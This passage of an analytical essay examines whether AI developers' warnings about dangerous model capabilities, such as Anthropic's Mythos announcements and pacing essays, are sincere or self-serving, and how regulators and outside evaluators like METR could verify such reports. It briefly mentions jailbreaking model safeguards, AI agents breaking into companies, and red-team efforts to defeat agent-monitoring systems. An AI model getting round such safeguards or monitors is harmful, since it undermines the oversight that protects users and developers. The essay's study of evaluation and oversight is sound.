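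Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed the 80–90% figure, which depends on logs that only the company held. No restriction on open models followed. Anthropic got publicity, but it also had to tell customers that spies had fooled its product. LeCun may therefore have been right that the company overstated the AI's share of the work but wrong about why, since a firm that finds spies using its software has ordinary reasons to warn people.

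### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was much closer to a threshold report. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a wide release would be too risky. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto quotes its warning that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Anthropic instead offered the model to selected companies and institutions under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

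LeCun, who had left Meta by then, dismissed the alarm within days as "BS from self-delusion". According to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's*, he was responding to a claim by Aisle that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented. Aisle sells AI security products, so it also had an interest in the argument.

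The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already moving quickly. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The tests therefore confirmed that the model is unusually good at attacking weakly defended networks, but they did not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

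Aisle's claim is consistent with these results, because smaller models might be able to analyse many of the same flaws without being able to carry an attack through 32 steps.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. The institute had estimated in February that cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both companies' models had improved substantially faster than this estimate.

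Sceptics used GPT-5.5 to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, describes their argument: GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its launch. This is good evidence that Anthropic's lead was short, but weaker evidence about the danger. A few weeks without a catastrophe do not show that a model is harmless, and safeguards may have stopped some people from misusing GPT-5.5.

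The claim that the warning was marketing is harder to test, because a true warning can also sell a product. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* describes the cynical view that every large company will want a model powerful enough to threaten global security. By June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, including Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI models. Newcomer itself concludes that Anthropic's message is good marketing because the company means it.

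Holding the model back also had a downside for Anthropic. In an October post on X, Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account that quotes the post, does not dispute that the delay happened. GPT-5.5's results make the loss plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have earned from an earlier release, or whether it had enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

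If Amodei's dates are right, Anthropic had a model it could have released in February and waited about two months, until April, to warn the public. It may have spent that time testing the model and preparing Glasswing. Only internal records could show when the company understood how dangerous the model was, or whether commercial plans affected the date of the announcement.

The warning had no immediate effect on rivals, but it did change the politics of AI regulation. Alberto argues that Mythos Preview was the main cause of President Trump's June executive order on testing frontier models, although the administration had until then opposed almost any AI regulation. He also mentions two other likely causes, Sacks's departure from his White House post and growing public concern about AI in both parties. If Anthropic had hoped that its warning would restrict its competitors, the order achieved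 little, because it made testing voluntary. Within two weeks, the government had used a different power against Anthropic.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Early in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public, with safeguards that blocked requests about hacking and biology. It planned to give selected institutions Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model because officials feared that users could "jailbreak" them, meaning get around their safeguards. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to exclude only foreign nationals.

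| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's directive | Already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration, according to a source |
| 25 June | Both models still off | News breaks that White House offices have asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | May restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners"; Fable 5 stays off | Announces a preview for partners approved by the government |
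| July | Has restored access by the end of the month | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company up to that time. The order came weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Anthropic objected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

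That objection is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted an industry-wide freeze. Its own best models were already off the market, so it would have lost little and might have gained a good deal if the government had applied the standard to OpenAI and Google too. But Anthropic may have attacked the standard only because that seemed the quickest way to get its models back on the market, since officials did not want to shut down the whole industry.

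Wingrove and Metz do not say who told officials that the safeguards could fail. It would matter if the source was a company that sells its own models. Such a company could use a tip like this to restrict a rival without making any claim about its own models, and it would not need to have the most capable model.

The White House's cyber and science offices then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company did not want to release models this way in the long term.

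News reports differ on how far the restrictions on Anthropic led to the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that OpenAI had to delay the full release after officials found capabilities similar to those behind the restrictions on Anthropic. The source who spoke to Axios said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. The source denied that the administration had suddenly become stricter and said it had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability.

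Both accounts can be true. In both, the government acted because of what GPT-5.6 could do, and officials judged it by comparing it with Anthropic's models. The Axios source disputes only that the action against Anthropic started the process. One anonymous source cannot settle that, particularly one whose version presents OpenAI as cooperative from the start.

The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies decided when to release their models and needed no permission. That was legally correct, but OpenAI had still held back a product it wanted to sell, after seeing the government force its closest competitor to withdraw two models.

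In this episode a restriction reached a rival, and Anthropic's earlier warning probably helped bring it about by making "Mythos-like" a category that officials worried about. But the result was nearly the opposite of what a strategic reporter would want. Anthropic could not sell its two best models anywhere for "several weeks", by Nolan's account, while OpenAI could keep selling its existing products and had to delay a new one by a few weeks at most. The earlier calculation showed that a leader profits from a freeze only if it can keep selling the model it has reported.

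The government may also have had reasons unrelated to any safety report. It had been feuding with Anthropic since the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations described the concerns behind the June directive as "undefined". Even LeCun sided with Anthropic this time, comparing the restriction to banning the printing press in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

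### The September call to slow down

Anthropic had already raised the idea of an industry-wide slowdown on 4 June, in a report on AI systems that help build their successors. It suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing development, provided that all the leading developers took part and could prove they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

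By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signers. Nolan reports that the statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that developers should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an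 international agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other developers.

Outsiders had good evidence for part of this, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and METR had investigated it. The forecast about taking over the internet was Amodei's own judgement. He cited a rival's accident as a reason to slow the whole industry, though he added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and that every company should act as if the attack had been its own.

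Amodei's critics can point to his statement in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. But if all companies slow down together, the leading ones, which included Anthropic and OpenAI, also keep their lead.

Sacks replied the next day. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), from the conservative site Townhall, reproduces his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to "go ahead" and said that demanding their preferred regulation first would show they were seeking regulatory capture. He also accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption to form a cartel, and disputed METR's independence from Anthropic.

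Sacks's argument would be strong against a company with a large lead, but neither of two close competitors could safely pause alone. Antitrust law might forbid them to pause together, which is why Amodei wanted the government involved. Sacks also suggested a motive that has little to do with restricting rivals. Both companies faced enormous legal claims if their models caused a damaging cyberattack, so they had a business reason to become more careful.

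Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that audits burden startups more because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. The same effect appears in Hviid and Olczak's model of fixed costs. The article names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, because its open models were about four months behind the best closed ones and might catch up unless regulation stopped them. It also notes that Anthropic was about to go public and that some of its investors fund groups campaigning for AI regulation. That funding is a reason to ask how independent the groups are, but one would equally expect it from rich people who fear AI and have invested in a cautious developer.

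Amodei's rivals did not treat the proposal as an attack. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

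The Chinese complaint has more basis in Amodei's words than most of the American complaints do. He openly supports export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to hold back Chinese developers. The controls would also affect developers that an American freeze could not. But Amodei gives a national-security reason for them, and many American politicians with no stake in Anthropic want them too.

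### OpenAI's parallel campaign

OpenAI had made its own appeal on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. In an essay of his own, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four bills in California. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the hostile newsletter Malone News, highlights the final section of Lehane's essay, "Use the window", in which he wrote that the opportunity for AI policy was open for now and that OpenAI intended to use it.

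Lobbyists for any cause talk this way after a disaster. This disaster was OpenAI's own, and the company may have wanted rules to regain public trust, or to make the problem look like the industry's rather than its own. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra had delayed only OpenAI's work, so it too looks more like a setback for the company than a move against its rivals.

OpenAI's campaign matters for judging Anthropic's because if one leader were using safety to hold back the other, the other would probably resist. Their agreement suggests either that they had the same fears or that they shared an interest in restricting the companies behind them. The second explanation is possible under Salop and colleagues' model, in which a rule can raise the profits of several large firms at once. But it does not easily explain the support from Musk, whose company was behind, or from Meta's chief scientist.

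### The training delay and the stock-market listing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had followed its own advice and postponed the first and longest stage of training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and imposed a 14-day waiting period before it used a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei asked Congress to make a longer waiting period mandatory for every frontier developer.

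He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up almost half of it. On its own, a voluntary delay is the opposite of raising rivals' costs, since it holds Anthropic back and its competitors can use the time to catch up.

Critics focused on the timing. Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors appear to have rewarded the company heavily for its restraint.

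The essay probably deserves little of the credit. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month". The prospectus listed this as a risk to investors, because safety measures could slow Anthropic down compared with its competitors.

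Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as evidence of spin, because the company presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more credible, since a company can face serious legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Telling buyers beforehand that the next product would be late would also be an odd way to promote a share sale.

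The critic's other points are harder to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. Delaying a future model costs a company little in the quarter when it sells its shares, although the new hold on releases could reduce Anthropic's revenue soon afterwards.

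Other critics suspected that Anthropic was worried about Google, and that Amodei wanted the government to stop self-improving AI just as Google was achieving it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the latest, released on 18 November, ranked first in a ranking of coding agents. In September, one of Google's product leaders had described seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

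The order of events doesn't support this very well. Anthropic had called for a way to slow such research in June, and had disclosed its own training delay before Google released the model that supposedly alarmed it. Google's progress might still have made a legal limit more attractive to Anthropic by the end of November. But a limit on using new models to build their successors would also have seriously restricted Anthropic's own work. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's help.

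In the second essay, Amodei also answered one of the September complaints. Townhall had criticised him for saying nothing about legal liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. He wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that following the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, who favours much stricter controls, welcomed this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thought the proposed audits could easily turn out to be ineffective.

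Anthropic had asked for less in its lobbying than in its essays. In the autumn it circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises this threshold as too high and warns that the bill could override stronger state laws. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that the company would narrow the part on state laws.

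The draft suggests a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks alleged. A company that wanted to stop its rivals would ask for a power the government could use easily and often. This bill would have been hard to use against anyone, which would suit every large developer, including Anthropic.

### Motive and effect

The most suspicious pattern in Anthropic's conduct, which its critics rarely mention, is that Amodei's position on slowing AI development moved with the company's commercial interest. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023. OpenAI was well ahead at the time, so a freeze would have kept Anthropic behind it. By 2026, when he had come to support slowing down, Anthropic was one of the two leaders.

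Amodei has a reasonable explanation. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, and he compares looking for dangerous behaviour in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, so the case for slowing down had become stronger. Amodei also argued for regulation before a Senate committee in July 2023, when Anthropic was behind its rivals and had no lead to protect. He still rejects a complete pause, although it would preserve Anthropic's position better than a slowdown.

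The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, and more than one may be. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but still considers the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. An executive who is sincerely worried and also stands to profit may not know which motive prompted a warning. Emails showing that executives timed a warning around a rival's launch would be much better evidence than anything now public.

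The effects of these warnings are easier to judge than the motives behind them. None of them triggered an automatic restriction on a competitor, because no law provided for one. Generic drug makers faced a regulator that could block their products, while an AI developer in 2026 mostly faced bad publicity and informal pressure. Even if AI companies behaved well under those conditions, that is weak evidence of what they would do once a report could reliably stop a rival.

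If anything, the events of June 2026 gave developers a reason to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had described its models' hacking ability more openly than anyone else, and it was the first to have its models forced off the market. Developers might respond by testing less thoroughly or describing their results in milder terms.

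## How can a regulator tell a sound report from a self-serving one?

A regulator that receives a threshold report has to decide how far to trust a company that may gain or lose billions from the response. It will rarely have good evidence of the company's motives, as the disputes over Anthropic show, but it can assess how credible an interested party's claims are and which checks would make them more credible.

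### The value of an unchecked report

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but that it becomes vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose the danger of a new AI model is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants a restriction exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer knows the true figure and wants a restriction 10 points stricter, to hold back rivals. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a danger of 50 would claim 60. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then add 20, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

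The developer can credibly report at most two levels of danger, "low" and "high". "Low" means a danger below 30, and the regulator responds with a restriction of 15, the middle of that range. "High" means anything from 30 to 100, and the regulator responds with 65. At a danger of exactly 30, the developer would like a restriction of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. If the developer wanted only 2 extra points of strictness, it could credibly distinguish five levels. If it wanted 25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports.

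A report of "high" danger covers a much wider range than a report of "low" here, so a developer that wants a freeze gives the regulator more precise information when it calls its model safe than when it calls it dangerous. The theory assumes that the regulator knows how much extra strictness the developer wants. In practice the regulator would have to guess, because a leading developer's gain from a freeze depends on private information, such as when its next model will be ready.

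A regulator could also consider how often such reports turn out to be right. Suppose that one new model in ten is truly dangerous, and that developers report 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. The mistaken reports need not be lies, and many might come from developers that could not rule out a danger. An independent body then tests every reported model, and its test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time in each direction. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

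| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that developers report | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Reports that the second test confirms | 81 | 18 | 82% |
| Reports that it does not confirm | 9 | 162 | 5% |

An unchecked report is right only one time in three, because safe models are so common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false reports than true ones. If a second test confirms the report, the chance that it is right rises to about 82%. In the earlier invented example, a $1.5bn freeze was worth its cost only if the chance of danger was above 75%, so confirmation could change the decision. A model may still be dangerous if the second test doesn't confirm the report, since that test misses nine dangerous models.

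These figures also assume that the two tests make their errors independently. Suppose instead that half of the 180 mistaken reports come from a flaw that the second test shares, such as tasks whose answers have leaked onto the internet. The second test would wrongly confirm all 90 of those reports and 9 of the other 90, and a confirmed report would be right only 45% of the time. If the second tester repeated all of the developer's mistakes, its agreement would not make a report any more likely to be right.

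### Reports that hurt the reporter

A report is more credible if it hurts the company that makes it, because a dishonest company would usually not find it worth making. Economists call such a report a *costly signal*. In the 24-month example, the leader gained $12bn from a six-month freeze because it could keep selling the model it had reported. If it withdrew that model for the six months and had nothing else to sell, it would end up $6bn worse off than if it had not made the report, so it would be unlikely to do this just to delay a rival.

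But an honest developer would lose the same $6bn, and might keep quiet to avoid the loss. A regulator that believed only reports that hurt the developer making them would miss some true ones. It would learn more from a signal that harms a liar more than an honest company. For example, any developer that hands its model to a demanding outside tester gives up some secrecy, but a developer that has exaggerated also risks exposure. A fine for false reports would increase the difference in harm.

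In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

Even when a firm makes a real sacrifice, the regulator can't be sure of its motive. In *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) explains how a firm can profit by voluntarily exceeding a legal standard. The regulator does not know how much a cleaner process costs, and would require it only if it were cheap. A firm that adopts the process early shows that the cost is bearable. The regulator then requires it of everyone, including a rival that finds it more expensive.

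Suppose the mandated process costs the first firm $10m a year and its rival $40m. If the mandate weakens the rival enough for the first firm to earn an extra $25m a year, it comes out $15m a year ahead. The regulator has learned something true about the cost, and the mandate may well be good policy, but the firm accepted its own cost to burden its rival.

Anthropic's recent conduct is consistent with this model, and also with sincere concern. It paired its 14-day waiting period with a request that Congress impose a longer one on every frontier developer. Amodei calls such voluntary steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He also says Anthropic wants to show that responsible practices are possible so that competitors will adopt them. A regulator can reasonably conclude that Anthropic can tolerate a two-week wait, but would need other evidence to know whether the wait would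 hurt a rival more and whether Anthropic had that in mind.

### What a second test requires

Checking a report takes time and money, so a regulator has to choose which reports to check. Townsend (1979) studied a similar choice in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. An investor finances a business but cannot see its income without paying for an audit, and the owner is tempted to understate it. In Townsend's solution, the owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the owner claims to be unable to pay it. Auditing an owner who pays in full would be wasteful, because that owner has nothing to gain by lying about the remaining income.

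A regulator could usually accept a developer's report that its model has crossed a capability threshold if the report would restrict only that developer. It should focus its checks on reports that would also restrict rivals. It needs separate checks for developers that report nothing, since a developer may gain by hiding a danger.

The second tester should repeat the developer's own test, which would expose false figures, and then run different tasks to see whether the figures support the developer's conclusion. Results can vary widely between sets of tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the company's simulated network attacks and none of Irregular's.

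The tester should choose its tasks, number of attempts and pass mark before it sees the model, and keep the tasks secret from developers. Otherwise it would have the same discretion over the result that developers have in their own tests. The tester also needs a version of the model without safeguards, the records of the original test, and enough computing power for a fair attempt.

A tester that builds its own harness may miss an ability the model has, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest, but one that uses the developer's harness may repeat the developer's errors. Running the test with both harnesses and publishing both scores would at least show how much the result depends on the harness.

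Access also creates a security risk. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026. The key was only for public models, but a tester with access to an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills would be a much more attractive target.

### How fast the test has to be

In the 24-month example, the leader gains $2bn for every month the freeze lasts. If the regulator lifts an unconfirmed freeze after one month, the leader's gain falls from $12bn to $2bn. A 150-day deadline, like the one for drug petitions, would leave the leader with almost $10bn.

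Recent assessments inside AI companies give a rough idea of how long outside work takes. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI also took three weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Apollo Research is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

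| Time until the regulator lifts an unconfirmed freeze | Outside work that takes about as long | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | METR's tests of monitoring systems | $1.4bn |
| Eleven weeks | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | $5bn |
| Four months | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | $8bn |
| Six months | No check before the freeze ends | $12bn |

All of these projects involved more than repeating one capability test. OpenAI ran the tests behind its first warning about Astra in a few days, so an outside body that already had access, staff and tasks might be able to repeat them within a month. Most of the delay would probably come from arranging those things after the report arrived.

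The regulator also has to decide whether to freeze the industry during the test or wait for the result. Suppose the leader exaggerates the danger of a safe model, the test takes a month, and it wrongly confirms the report 10% of the time. If the regulator freezes the industry during the test, the leader gains $2bn in nine cases out of ten and $12bn in the tenth, or $3bn on average. If the regulator waits for the result, the leader gains only in the tenth case, for an average of $1.2bn. But waiting gives rivals another month to work on models that may be just as dangerous, which is a serious risk if the report is true.

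### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before its general release. Axios reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Their help may have made the tests faster and better, but a tester that relies on the developer's experts can also adopt their mistakes.

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had some experience comparing rival companies' models. In 2024, it and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using two OpenAI models for reference, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A regulator would need a similar comparison when one developer claims that everyone's models have become dangerous.

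However, CAISI could not require a test, because testing was voluntary. CAISI is also part of the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, so a developer in dispute with the administration might doubt its neutrality. CAISI is probably better protected from commercial pressure than political pressure.

The UK AI Security Institute has produced the best outside evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, and its hacking tests allow comparisons between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It sells no AI products and has less reason to take sides between American companies. But an American regulator would have to rely on a foreign agency that could not force an American developer to hand over an unreleased model. The institute's published work on Mythos Preview also did not establish how the model would perform against active defenders, and a threshold report might make a claim about that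 very ability.

### METR's checks on Anthropic

METR has had much deeper access than most outside testers, but much of its work on Anthropic examines the company's arguments without repeating its tests. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments but may miss a badly run test.

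In May 2026, METR said publicly that the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey and said the argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the August report. There, the company put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too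 high than too low, and conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These checks exposed a possible under-report, but they are weaker evidence that METR would catch a developer exaggerating. The best evidence for that is METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, when it declined to treat a time horizon of more than 270 hours as a robust result.

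Outsiders also struggle to check METR's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely and list what was missing, but that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would have liked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

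McCandlish's reason is fair, but it also applies to a threshold report that would force those other developers to stop work because of evidence they could not see. A regulator that could read the unredacted version could judge the evidence without giving Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for months, with access similar to an employee's. They could check a threshold report quickly because they would already know the company's systems. They might also learn when staff first obtained the result, which a tester who arrived after the announcement could not discover by testing the model. That would help expose a developer that had held back a sound report until a rival's launch.

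Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun such work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

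Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in that tier. A regulator can infer very little from an evaluator's silence if the evaluator needs the developer's permission to contradict it publicly.

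OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz thinks that the four are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

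These first assessments at OpenAI focus on whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work. They were not designed to check a claim that a model could, for example, break into defended networks. The teams would probably need extra specialists and a separate agreement to check such a claim.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Anthropic has said that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on one client, but an evaluator may still hesitate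 to embarrass a client that gives it other business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

David Sacks, in remarks quoted by Townhall, accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues in more detail that METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably have required METR to step aside.

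METR responds to the financial part of the charge on its website, saying it depends on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. It also says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in its company assessments. METR states separately that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

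This rules out direct payment but not money from people who have invested in Anthropic. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support on its website. According to a Townhall column, the fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, but the column is a weak source because its author says that Claude wrote nearly all of it.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a broader accusation by the writer Kevin Bass, who claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check Bass's claims. Forbes estimated the stake at $500m in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. Protos calculates that 0.8% could be worth over $7bn at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that a foundation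 held all the shares and that he got no personal benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

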